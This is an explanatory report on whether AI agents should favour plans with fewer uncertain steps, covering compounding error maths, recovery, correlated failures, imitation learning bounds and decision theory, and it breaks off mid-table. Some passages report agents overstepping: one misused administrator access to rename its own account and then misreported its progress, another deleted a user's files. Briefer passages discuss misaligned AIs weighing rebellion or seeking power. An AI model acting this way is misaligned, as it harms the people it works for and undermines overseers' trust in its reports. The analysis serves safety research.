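# Should AI agents prefer plans that depend on fewer uncertain steps?

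## What the question means and the arithmetic behind it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, opening files, filling in forms and sending messages. It looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A long task can take hundreds of actions, and one mistake may spoil the outcome. One proposed remedy is to build agents that prefer plans with fewer steps that could go wrong.

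Suppose a small company asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive that is nearly full. The agent could move one big folder of old video recordings to an archive service in four steps: reserve space, copy the folder, check the copy, and delete the original. Or it could remove duplicate files across the whole drive, which would take ten steps, including comparing contents, working out which copy people use, writing to the owners, interpreting their answers, and repairing links. Removing duplicates is more work, but it avoids the archive fee and makes files easier to find.

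Each of these is a plan, a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal. A plan may also include instructions for what to do if something goes wrong ("if the archive service refuses the folder, split it in two"). According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, an agent in the real world needs more than a fixed sequence because it does not know what will happen when it acts. Planning and execution are separate skills. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. A preference for safer plans guides planning in order to prevent problems during execution.

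A step is one action or decision in the plan, and its step success rate is the probability that it goes right. An uncertain step is one that the plan needs but the agent cannot count on. The step may be uncertain because of chance (the archive service is down), the agent's own errors (the agent misreads a folder name), or ignorance (the agent does not know that the accountant opens one of those "duplicates" every quarter). Opening the drive is also a step, but not an uncertain one, because it almost always works.

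The standard way to compare plans is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the archive plan works 81% of the time and is then worth €1,000 to the company, while the duplicate hunt works 60% of the time and is then worth €1,500. Either plan is worth nothing if it fails. The expected utilities are €810 and €900, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks the duplicate hunt, even though it has ten steps and fails about twice as often.

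A much quicker way to empty a drive is to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year. If the company never meant to lose its old contracts, that is a drastic action, meaning one with large effects that are hard to undo and that the agent's principal (the person or organisation it works for) did not intend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an everyday example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new version keeps the principle on controlling side effects, but at a level that lets users override it.

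### Multiplying the steps

The 81% and the 60% come from a simple calculation. Assume that a plan has n necessary steps, that each goes right with the same probability p, that success or failure at one step has no bearing on the others, and that any failure ends the plan. Then

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds with probability p = 95%, a four-step plan succeeds 81% of the time and a ten-step plan 60%. If the steps differ in reliability, the plan's chance of success is the product of their separate rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Reliability engineers use this same independent-step model for machines whose parts must all work, and such a machine is less reliable than its least reliable part.

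The formula can also be used to find the longest task an agent can manage at a target success rate s, by setting pⁿ equal to s and solving for n. Sinha and colleagues write this length as H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up to a whole step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that gets 99% of its steps right. Its chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. For an agent that gets 95% right, the chance drops below one half at 14 steps.

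| Step success rate | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Falls below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

Sinha and colleagues point out that these figures, usually quoted as bad news for agents, also mean that once step accuracy is high, a small improvement in it greatly increases the length of plan an agent can complete. When errors are rare, the length at which a plan has a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. A hundred-step plan with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting the plan to fifty steps or raising step accuracy to 99.5% would each increase that to 61%. An agent in the middle of a job can mostly only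 choose the shorter plan, while its developers can work on improving step accuracy.

The model assumes constant, independent step success rates and no chance to correct a mistake, but real agents break these assumptions in more than one direction. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks, the next step goes wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Yet in *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found that chains of 20 subtasks succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of the subtask success rates predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right.

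### Why counting steps is not enough

Even in this model, the number of steps is only a proxy for the product of their success rates, which determines how reliable the plan is. Suppose the archive service is flaky, so that each of the four archive steps works 90% of the time, while the ten steps of the duplicate hunt are routine and work 97% of the time each. The four-step plan then succeeds 66% of the time and the ten-step plan 74%. A step that is certain to work multiplies the product by one, so adding any number of such steps leaves the plan just as reliable, though they may take time and money.

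The number of steps also depends on how finely the plan is divided. Copying the video folder could be one step with a 90% success rate, or two steps, "send the files" and "receive confirmation", with success rates just under 95% each. This doubles the count without changing the overall chance of success. Wang and colleagues face the same problem when measuring the length of an agent's run, which could be counted in turns, tool calls, hours, or changes to the outside world. In one run they describe, only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two did the damage. They conclude that no single step count defines a long task. If a developer rewards an agent for low step counts, the agent could lower them by describing its plans more coarsely.

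Some extra steps make a plan safer. An agent that skips checking the archive copy shortens its plan from four steps to three, but if the copy is incomplete, the agent will find out only after deleting the original.

Fallbacks make the number of uncertain steps an even worse guide to a plan's chance of success. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on people's and companies' strategies for making AI safe, contrasts plans in which every condition must hold with plans in which any one of several is enough. If three independent conditions are each 70% likely to hold, a plan that needs all three succeeds 34% of the time, while a plan that needs any one of the same three succeeds 97% of the time. The essay recommends plans that depend on few conditions, but corrects this in a footnote, which says that the real aim is a high joint probability and that fewer conditions usually means a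 higher one. That rule of thumb is reasonable for an agent that has only a vague idea of its success rate at each step and no reason to think one plan's steps are harder than another's, but poor for an agent with better information.

### How strong a preference?

"Prefer plans with fewer uncertain steps" could mean at least three things, and they would have very different effects on the company's drive.

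The mildest version is a tie-breaker. The agent compares plans by expected utility and considers the number of uncertain steps only when two plans come out equal. This has almost no downside, but it would seldom change the agent's choice because exact ties are rare. Somebody would have to decide how close counts as a tie, and a generous margin would amount to a small penalty on uncertain steps.

The preference can take the form of a penalty, which trades uncertain steps against value. With a penalty of €10 per uncertain step, the archive plan scores €770 and the duplicate hunt €800, so the agent still chooses the hunt. At €20 per step, the scores are €730 and €700, and the agent switches to the archive plan. In *Markovian Models Anxious to Stay on the Beaten Path*, Vanhée and de Graaf formalise a related idea from human psychology, that people often give up some reward for a simpler, predictable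 plan because it spares them anxiety.

A fixed penalty per step has the same faults as counting steps, but the penalty can instead depend on each step's probability of success, p. If the penalty is −ln(p), a certain step adds nothing, a step that works 99% of the time adds about 0.01, and one that works 90% of the time adds about 0.11. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total penalty is −ln of the whole plan's success probability. Ten steps at 97% now total 0.30 and four steps at 90% total 0.42, so the plan that is more likely to succeed gets the smaller penalty. But the agent then counts the same probability twice, once in the expected utility and again in the penalty, and it needs a reason to do so.

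The strictest version is a hard limit that rules out any plan with more than, say, five uncertain steps, however valuable the plan is. Applied literally, this allows a plan of four coin flips, which succeeds 6% of the time, and rejects a plan of ten steps that are each 99.9% reliable, which succeeds 99% of the time. Still, limits are easy to state and enforce, and cruder ones are already common. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of 86 deployed systems in a study by Melissa Pan and colleagues run at most ten steps before someone intervenes. Those limits count every step, including certain ones, and a person takes over when the limit is reached, whereas under a planning limit the agent would look for a different plan. If no plan fits under the planning limit, the agent has to stop or ask.

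### Three claims

The case for building the preference into agents rests on three claims.

1. Plans that depend on fewer uncertain steps succeed more often.
2. An agent should favour such plans by more than expected utility already does.
3. An agent that does so is also less likely to take drastic actions.

This report calls them the success claim, the extra-weight claim and the safety claim. The success claim is true by arithmetic if the independent-step model holds and the steps are equally reliable, but the arithmetic doesn't establish how often real tasks meet both conditions.

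The extra-weight claim is stronger, because expected utility already accounts for uncertain steps. If the archive plan and the duplicate hunt were both worth €1,000, their expected utilities would be €810 and €600, and an agent maximising expected utility would choose the archive without any added preference for short plans. The extra weight changes the choice only when the riskier plan pays enough to make up for its failures, as it does at €1,500, and the agent then turns down the option that is better on average. Whether that can be wise is a question for decision theory, and the answer depends partly on whether the agent's probabilities are reliable.

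The safety claim does not follow from the success claim. A success rate measures how often a plan reaches its goal and leaves out the side effects that make an action drastic. Deleting every file that nobody has opened for a year frees the space in one step and almost never fails. That plan would win a tie-break against the archive plan, receive the smallest penalty of any plan, and pass any hard limit. On this task, a preference for fewer uncertain steps favours the worst plan available, unless the agent's estimate of value includes the lost contracts.

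Wang and colleagues describe a run that partly fits this pattern. An agent in a simulated software company had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Turner up in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to the wrong person and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This was mild for a drastic action, because an administrator can change a name back. Some changes can't be undone; as Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent". Still, the agent made an unauthorised change to a shared system when a search would have been enough, and the shortcut did not work.

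A better argument for the safety claim concerns drastic actions that take many steps. An AI that tried to take power from the people running it would need many things to go right. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that AIs with goals their developers did not intend, if they were also averse to risk, would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a poor chance of a successful rebellion. Aversion to risk is different from aversion to uncertain steps, but either could discourage an AI from attempting such a complicated plan. Neither does much to prevent a drastic action that takes only one step, such as running a delete command.

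How uncertain a step is also depends on what counts as success. Deleting files is almost certain to succeed if the files only have to disappear. If success also requires that nobody wanted them, the step becomes very uncertain, because the agent doesn't know what the company wants, and the preference for fewer uncertain steps begins to favour caution. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* asks for something close to this. It says the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask. But asking adds a step, and the owner of the files may be on holiday, so an agent that only counts steps has a reason not to ask.

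## Mathematical models of how errors add up along a plan

Real agents can correct mistakes, their failures can be correlated, and their reliability can change during a task. Accounting for any of these can greatly raise or lower the independent-step model's prediction.

### When the agent can recover

An interrupted copy doesn't have to sink the archive plan, because the agent can copy the folder again. This is recovery: noticing an error and undoing it or working around it before it ruins the task. Without recovery, a plan of ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time. Suppose the agent notices four in five of its failures and retries each of those steps once. A step then succeeds with probability

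0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.972

and the plan with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 75%. The agent is no better at any single attempt than before, yet the plan succeeds more than twice as often.

Further retries would add little. Even with unlimited retries, each step would reach only 97.8% and the plan 80%, because the agent never retries a failure it has missed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove a general version of this. Let ρ be the chance that a check rejects an attempt, α the share of accepted results that are wrong, R the number of attempts allowed at each step, and N the number of steps. If ρ and α are no higher than this at any step the agent reaches without error, then

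P(success) ≥ [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

The first factor is the chance that some attempt passes the check before the agent runs out of attempts, and the second is the chance that the accepted result is right. In the ten-step example, the check rejects 8% of attempts, accepts 90% that are right and accepts 2% that are wrong, so α is 2/92, or about 2.2%. Retrying reduces ρᴿ but doesn't change α. To guarantee a 90% success rate by this formula, α has to stay below about 1% for a ten-step plan and below 0.1% for a hundred-step plan. Longer plans therefore need better checks, however many times the agent can retry. This is a worst case because it assumes that no later step repairs a wrong result that the agent has accepted.

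Retrying one step also takes far fewer attempts than restarting the plan. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, a plan has 100 steps, and the agent can attempt each one up to 12 times. A check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. The plan succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If the agent restarted the plan after every rejection, it would have to pass 100 checks in a row, each with a 50% chance, which would take more than 10³⁰ attempts on average.

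It therefore matters a great deal to an agent choosing between plans whether a step can be repeated. A plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has a 75% chance of success if the agent can check and redo the steps, compared with 66% for a plan with four such steps that it cannot check and redo.

An agent often carries on for a while with a mistake that it could still correct, but the models so far cover only errors that it catches at once or never catches. Wang and colleagues model this delay in an appendix, with three possible states for a run. A clean run has no uncorrected error, a contaminated run has one that has not yet ruined the task, and a failed run can no longer recover. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

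They set the chance of a new error at each clean step (q) to 3% and the chance that a contaminated run fails at each step (b) to 5%, then follow the run for 100 steps. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), about 11% of runs have not failed by the end, and fewer than half of those are clean. If the agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step (r = 25%), about 64% have not failed, and nearly all of those are clean. A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability b / (r + b), which is 1 when r is zero and one in six when r is 25%. With r at 25%, the agent still makes a new error in 3% of clean steps, but only about 0.5% of clean steps introduce an error that leads to failure before the agent recovers.

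Even a recovery rate r of 5% raises survival to 31%, about the same improvement as making half as many errors. Wang and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not measurements. In the 95 failed runs they annotated, no response to an error fully removed it, but a sample of failures cannot give the recovery rate across all runs.

Models of this kind can have many more states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps in agents' logs into groups, such as planning and reading a tool's output, then estimates how often each leads to another, to success or to failure. If Q is the table of probabilities of moving between intermediate states and S lists the chance of moving directly from each one to success, the chance of eventual success from each state is (I − Q)⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix. This calculation works only if the next move depends on the current state and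 not on how the agent got there, which is doubtful for a language model because it processes its whole history at every step. The method therefore tests whether a model based on the last two states fits the logs better than one based on only the last.

### When failures are correlated

Suppose all ten steps of a plan depend on the archive service, which works on nine days out of ten and is otherwise down all day. Each step still works 90% of the time, but the steps succeed or fail together, so the plan succeeds 90% of the time, instead of the 35% we would get if the steps failed independently. At the other extreme, suppose exactly one of the ten steps fails in every run, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails. Each step again works 90% of the time, but the plan never succeeds. So from the step success rates alone, we can conclude only that the plan succeeds between 0% and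 90% of the time.

Weaker correlation also helps. Suppose half of all runs are easy, with steps that work 99% of the time, and half are hard, with steps that work 81% of the time. The average step still works 90% of the time, but the ten-step plan succeeds 51% of the time, because most easy runs succeed. In general, when a shared condition sets the same success rate p for all n steps of a run, the average of pⁿ is at least as high as the nth power of the average p. Variation within a run has the opposite effect. If every run has five steps at 99% and five at 81%, the plan succeeds 33% of the time, slightly less than with ten steps at 90%.

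Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach a different conclusion. They argue that positive correlation between errors makes success fall faster with length than the independent-step model predicts. Their derivation takes a plan of T steps with error rate ε and assumes that every pair of failures has covariance ρε², a measure of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. (Their ρ is unrelated to the rejection rate above.) The number of failed steps then has variance Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε², which is correct. From this they infer that

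P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

The archive service is a counterexample, so the inference is wrong. With ten perfectly correlated steps, ε is 0.1 and the covariance is 0.09, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the plan's success rate, but the true rate is 90%. In the milder example of easy and hard runs, the bound is 26% and the true rate is 51%. The mistake is easiest to see in a two-step plan, where the chance that both steps succeed is exactly (1 − ε)² plus the covariance. That chance rises as the covariance grows, while the bound falls.

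The trouble lies in the move from variance to the chance of no failures at all. Correlation leaves the average number of failures where it was, at one per run in these examples. The variance rises because the failures bunch together in fewer runs, and that leaves more runs with none. (For three or more steps one can construct odd cases in which every pair of failures is positively correlated and the plan still does worse than independence predicts, but a shared condition like the one above never has that effect.)

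Khanal and colleagues also state that the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to ε·e^(ρT). That can't be right for long plans, since a probability cannot exceed one. This error doesn't affect their measurements of success on long tasks, but a steeper decline than independent errors would produce needs another explanation, such as harder steps in the longer tasks.

An agent should count separate sources of uncertainty. A ten-step plan that depends entirely on one service with 90% reliability works 90% of the time, while a four-step plan that needs four unrelated services, each with 90% reliability, works 66% of the time. Simply counting steps would favour the four-step plan, even though it is more likely to fail.

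### When one error leads to more

Khanal and colleagues remark that "a confused agent tends to stay confused", which describes a first error making later errors more likely. If the agent misunderstands which folder holds the old recordings, it will reserve the wrong amount of space, copy the wrong files and delete the wrong originals. This differs from correlated failures, such as when an outage makes several steps fail without any of them causing the others.

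The difference shows up in the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Wang and colleagues write a plan's chance of survival as the product of (1 − hazard rate) over all its steps, which holds whether or not the steps are independent. In the example of easy and hard runs, the hazard rate falls from 10% at the first step to about 3.5% at the tenth, because an agent that has completed nine steps is probably in an easy run.

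Snowballing errors lower a plan's chance of success only if the plan can survive a first error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports error rates of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Suppose a 100-step job fails only if two steps in a row go wrong. If every step had a 3% error rate, the job would succeed 92% of the time. If the error rate rose to 40.4% after a mistake, it would succeed 31% of the time. The agent is equally good at avoiding a first error in both cases, but snowballing removes most of the benefit of being able to recover from it.

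This calculation assumes that the mistake causes the higher error rate. Some of the increase could instead come from difficult stretches of a task, where errors cluster without causing one another. To tell the two apart, researchers have to insert errors into an agent's history and see whether its later work gets worse, as Sinha and colleagues did. This matters because removing a mistake from an agent's notes helps if the mistake is causing new ones, but not if the next steps are simply hard.

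### Agents that learn by copying

The step success rate also depends on how the agent learned to act. Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions. The agent can be very accurate in situations that appear in the recordings but much less accurate elsewhere, including in situations created by its own mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the agent's average error rate in the situations an expert gets into. The chance that the agent has gone wrong by step t is then at most about tε. Up to that point it does exactly what the expert would do. Afterwards it may be in situations that no recording covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining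 step. Adding this up over the whole task gives ε × (1 + 2 + … + T), or roughly εT²/2. The published bound is a little looser:

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the total expected cost. With an error rate of 0.1%, the agent's extra cost is at most 0.4 on a task of 20 steps and at most 10 on a task of 100 steps, so a task five times as long has a maximum extra cost 25 times as high.

The bound limits accumulated cost, not the success rate. The chance of making any error at all is still at most Tε, so if the first error ends the plan, the squared factor doesn't make failure more likely. The squared factor matters on tasks where an agent that has gone off course keeps doing damage or wasting money until the end.

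Errors do accumulate this badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous prediction instead, an error carries over until another error happens to cancel it. The formula for this example gives about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100, whereas the 1% rate would suggest one.

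Ross and colleagues propose training the agent on the situations it gets itself into. In their method, DAgger, the agent attempts the task, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add those answers to the training data, retrain the agent and repeat. The bound then becomes

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To see where this comes from, imagine a task that the expert carries out from start to finish. Now let the agent take the first step and the expert the rest, then let the agent take the first two, and so on until the agent does everything. Each change affects the cost only if the agent and the expert would act differently at the step that has just changed hands. On average that happens with probability ε, and it adds at most u. There are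 T such changes, so the total is at most uTε.

If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the losses grow only in proportion to length. With u at 3, the task of 100 steps has an extra loss of at most 0.3 instead of 10. If a single wrong action ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the losses can again grow with the square of the length. The two values of ε are not quite comparable, though, because the second measures errors in the situations the agent reaches, which may well be harder than those the expert reaches. And because u describes what the expert could correct, the agent benefits only to the extent that it has learned to make the same corrections.

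Imitation without such corrections does not always get worse with length, as Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for programs that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is how language models begin their training. The usual training method penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. Summed over a sequence, those penalties measure how well the model fits the whole sequence. If some model of the kind being trained could match the expert exactly, the gap between the learned behaviour and the expert's depends on the number of recorded sequences and the range of models considered, not on the length of the sequences. The comparison scores each whole sequence between 0 and 1, so it fits a plan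 that either works or doesn't.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no available model can match the expert, the error of next-token prediction can again grow in proportion to length, even if one of the available models is good. A better learning method could avoid this in principle, but for a simple class of models they prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can avoid it entirely. Real language models learn from text written by millions of people who know things the models don't, so it would be rash to assume that an available model can match the expert.

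Errors can grow even faster in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are quantities such as forces or steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. A deviation that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. The paper also shows that an agent that copies an expert can avoid this if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. An office agent mostly chooses among separate commands, so its losses grow at worst as a power of the number of steps.

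These results give an agent trained by imitation a reason to prefer plans that keep it in familiar situations. Such plans are often conventional but only sometimes short.

### When an extra step makes a plan safer

A step that the plan needs and that might fail always lowers the chance of success, unless it makes some other step more likely to work. Take a check followed by one retry. Let p be the success rate of the original step, d the share of wrong results that the check catches, f the share of right results that it rejects by mistake, and c the chance that checking does no harm of its own. If the agent keeps the result of the retry without checking it again, then

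P(step succeeds) = c × p × [1 + (1 − p)(d − f)]

A harmless check helps whenever it rejects a larger share of wrong results than of right ones, and it helps most on the least reliable steps. If a step succeeds 90% of the time and a check catches 80% of its errors with no false alarms, the bracketed factor is 1.08, so the check is worth adding unless it does harm more than about 7% of the time. If the step succeeds 99% of the time, the factor is only 1.008, and the same check makes the plan worse if it does harm 1% of the time.

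The formula also assumes that earlier failures don't affect a retry's chance of success. If the archive service refuses the folder because it is too big, a second attempt will fail too, and the check is useful only because the agent can learn from it to try something else. Stricter checks can also add work. Liu and colleagues compare requiring several independent checkers to agree unanimously with requiring only a majority to approve. As plans get longer and need more checkers, unanimity can lead to so many rejections that the total work grows faster than the length of the plan. A majority vote avoids this if the checkers are clearly more likely to approve right results than wrong ones.

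An agent can also generate several candidates for each step and go with the majority. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses agents that do this, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the independent-step model to argue for this kind of voting. With a 3% error rate, a chain of 12 steps succeeds 69% of the time. With three independent attempts at each step and a majority vote, it succeeds 97% of the time, even if all the wrong attempts agree with one another. But copies of one model tend to misread the same instruction in the same way. If a third of the errors (1% of steps) affect all three copies at once, the success rate drops to 87%. Correlation between attempts at the same step therefore makes voting less effective, even though correlation between the steps of a plan usually improves its chance of success.

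A backup route adds the most steps but can still be the best choice. The company's agent could try the archive plan first and turn to the duplicate hunt if that fails, or the reverse. Suppose the agent notices four in five failures of whichever plan it tries first, and a failed first attempt does no lasting damage and doesn't affect the second.

| Plan | Uncertain steps | Chance of success | Expected utility |
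|---|---|---|---|
| Archive only | 4 | 81% | €810 |
| Duplicate hunt only | 10 | 60% | €900 |
| Archive, then hunt | up to 14 | 90% | €947 |
| Hunt, then archive | up to 14 | 86% | €1,159 |

Both combined plans beat both simple ones on success and on value, before accounting for the extra work. A limit of five uncertain steps would rule them out. An agent that counted only the steps every run requires would judge them more fairly, since the backup runs only after a failure. However, the assumption about lasting damage matters, because a failed search for duplicates may already have deleted files that somebody needs.

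Asking the user can reduce uncertainty that comes from the agent's ignorance. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that nobody needs a certain file, and the file's owner answers messages 70% of the time, always correctly. If the agent deletes the file without asking, it does the right thing 80% of the time and deletes a needed file 20% of the time. If it asks and deletes the file if no answer comes, those figures become 94% and 6%. If it asks and leaves the file alone until it gets an answer, it settles the matter only 70% of the time, but it never deletes a file that somebody needs.

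## Decision theory on leaving less to chance

The main objection to giving extra weight to plans with fewer uncertain steps is that expected utility already accounts for every chance of failure, so a penalty on uncertain steps would count those chances twice.

If the agent subtracts the penalty of −ln(p) per step from the logarithm of a plan's expected utility, it in effect multiplies the plan's value by its chance of success twice. The archive plan then scores 0.81 × 0.81 × €1,000, or €656, and the duplicate hunt scores 0.60 × 0.60 × €1,500, or €540. Because of the second count, the agent picks the archive plan and gives up €90 of expected value, or €9,000 over a hundred similar jobs. The hunt would have to be worth €1,350 on success to match the archive plan without the penalty, and about €1,820 with it.

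A penalty can look right because the utilities leave out a cost. In the example, a failed plan is worth nothing, but a failed clean-up of a shared drive usually leaves a mess. If failure costs €500 under either plan, the expected utilities fall to €715 for the archive plan and €700 for the hunt, and the agent prefers the archive plan without any penalty. The cost of failure belongs in the utilities, where it is counted once and at its actual size. Supporting the extra-weight claim requires a reason that a correct calculation of expected utility doesn't already include.

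### Agents with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow tests Nick Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Gallow proves that a rational agent whose goals we know nothing about is somewhat more likely to choose acts that "leave less up to chance". At first, this seems like a reason for AI agents to prefer plans with fewer uncertain steps.

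Gallow's model starts with "worlds", which are complete descriptions of how things might turn out. The agent's desires are a function D that gives each world W a score, higher for worlds that suit the agent better. If P_A(W) is the probability of world W when the agent performs act A, the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Gallow represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing each world's score at random. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. For the result about chance, Gallow also assumes that all the scores follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). The description of a world includes what the agent did, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

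How much an act leaves to chance depends on how widely it spreads probability over the worlds. Gallow measures this by the magnitude of P_A:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The larger an act's magnitude, the less it leaves to chance. An act with one certain outcome has a magnitude of 1, compared with 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes and 0.32 for ten.

The bias comes from averaging. The expected utility of an act with only one possible outcome is a single random score, which may be very high or very low. The expected utility of an act with ten equally likely outcomes is the average of ten random scores, whose highs and lows mostly cancel out. The average's spread is smaller by exactly the factor ‖P_A‖. Acts with a wider spread rank both highest and lowest more often. The agent picks only the highest-ranked act, so it picks predictable acts more often than unpredictable ones.

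With only two acts there is no bias, because the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias is larger when one act has a certain outcome and the other two each have ten equally likely outcomes. Gallow's formula then gives the certain act a 43% chance of being chosen and each of the others about 28%.

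This bias is weak. As Gallow explained in the discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, "bias" means only that the agent chooses an act with probability above 1/N when there are N acts available. Among a thousand acts, a probability of 0.2% would count. The probability can never exceed one half, however predictable the act is, because the act beats any single rival only half the time. Gallow also proves a lower limit of 1/2ᴺ⁻¹, so even the least predictable of three acts has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

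Most tasks involve a series of choices. An agent could make them all at the start by choosing a contingency plan, which has an instruction for every situation the agent might meet. If the agent always sticks to its plan, the theorems apply to whole plans, and there are two opposing biases. The agent is more likely to begin with an act that leaves more choices open, because more contingency plans include that act. Theorems about power-seeking agents rest on a related effect. But those plans are often less predictable, which makes the agent less likely to choose any particular one.

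Suppose the agent can act now, with a certain outcome, or wait and then follow one of three plans with ten equally likely outcomes each. By Gallow's formula, predictability raises the chance of acting now from 25% to only 40%. If there are two ways of acting now, each with a certain outcome, the chance is 63%. So either the bias toward predictability or the bias toward waiting can be stronger. When a reader of the draft described a more realistic case, Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger.

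Several readers rejected the assumption that the scores are independent. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will like a world with 1,000 of them about as much as a world with 1,001. If the agent values all ten outcomes of an act alike, their scores don't cancel out, and the act ranks first as often as an act with one guaranteed outcome. The bias could therefore be much smaller in real decisions than in the model.

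Even at full strength, the bias towards leaving less to chance would not support the extra-weight claim. Gallow's agent maximises expected utility. The bias describes what an observer who doesn't know that agent's goals should expect it to do, but the company's agent has a known goal. Leaving less to chance is also different from succeeding. If plans can only succeed or fail, one that fails 81% of the time has the same magnitude as one that succeeds 81% of the time, so both leave the same amount to chance.

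### When the best-looking plan disappoints

A better reason for caution is that an agent works with estimates of expected utility, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*.

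The optimizer's curse weakens when some options really are better than others, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction shows that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper. At three standard deviations apart, the best option is chosen 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

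An inflated estimate doesn't make the choice worse if it belongs to the best plan anyway. It does harm mostly when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction. When the reader generated these nine labels at random, they ranged from 36 to 60. Anyone who chose the box labeled 60 would get 45 coins, five fewer than in the accurately labeled box.

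Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent would have expected before it analysed the plan. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior. Suppose plans for jobs like the company's are worth €700 on average, with a standard deviation of €150. The agent estimates €810 for the archive plan, with a typical error of €50, and €900 for the duplicate hunt, with a typical error of €300. Bayes' rule puts a weight of 150² / (150² + error²) on each estimate, which is 90% for the archive plan and 20% for the hunt. The revised values are €799 and €740, so the agent switches to the archive plan. It counts each chance of failure once and adds no penalty for uncertain steps. If the two typical errors had been equal, the hunt would have stayed ahead.

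The curse gives the agent some reason to count steps, because small errors in estimating each step's reliability grow with the length of a plan. The table shows what happens if the agent assumes that each step works 95% of the time but the true rate is slightly lower or higher.

| True step success rate | Archive plan (4 steps) | Duplicate hunt (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 75%, worth €750 | 48%, worth €730 |
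| 95% | 81%, worth €810 | 60%, worth €900 |
| 97% | 89%, worth €890 | 74%, worth €1,110 |

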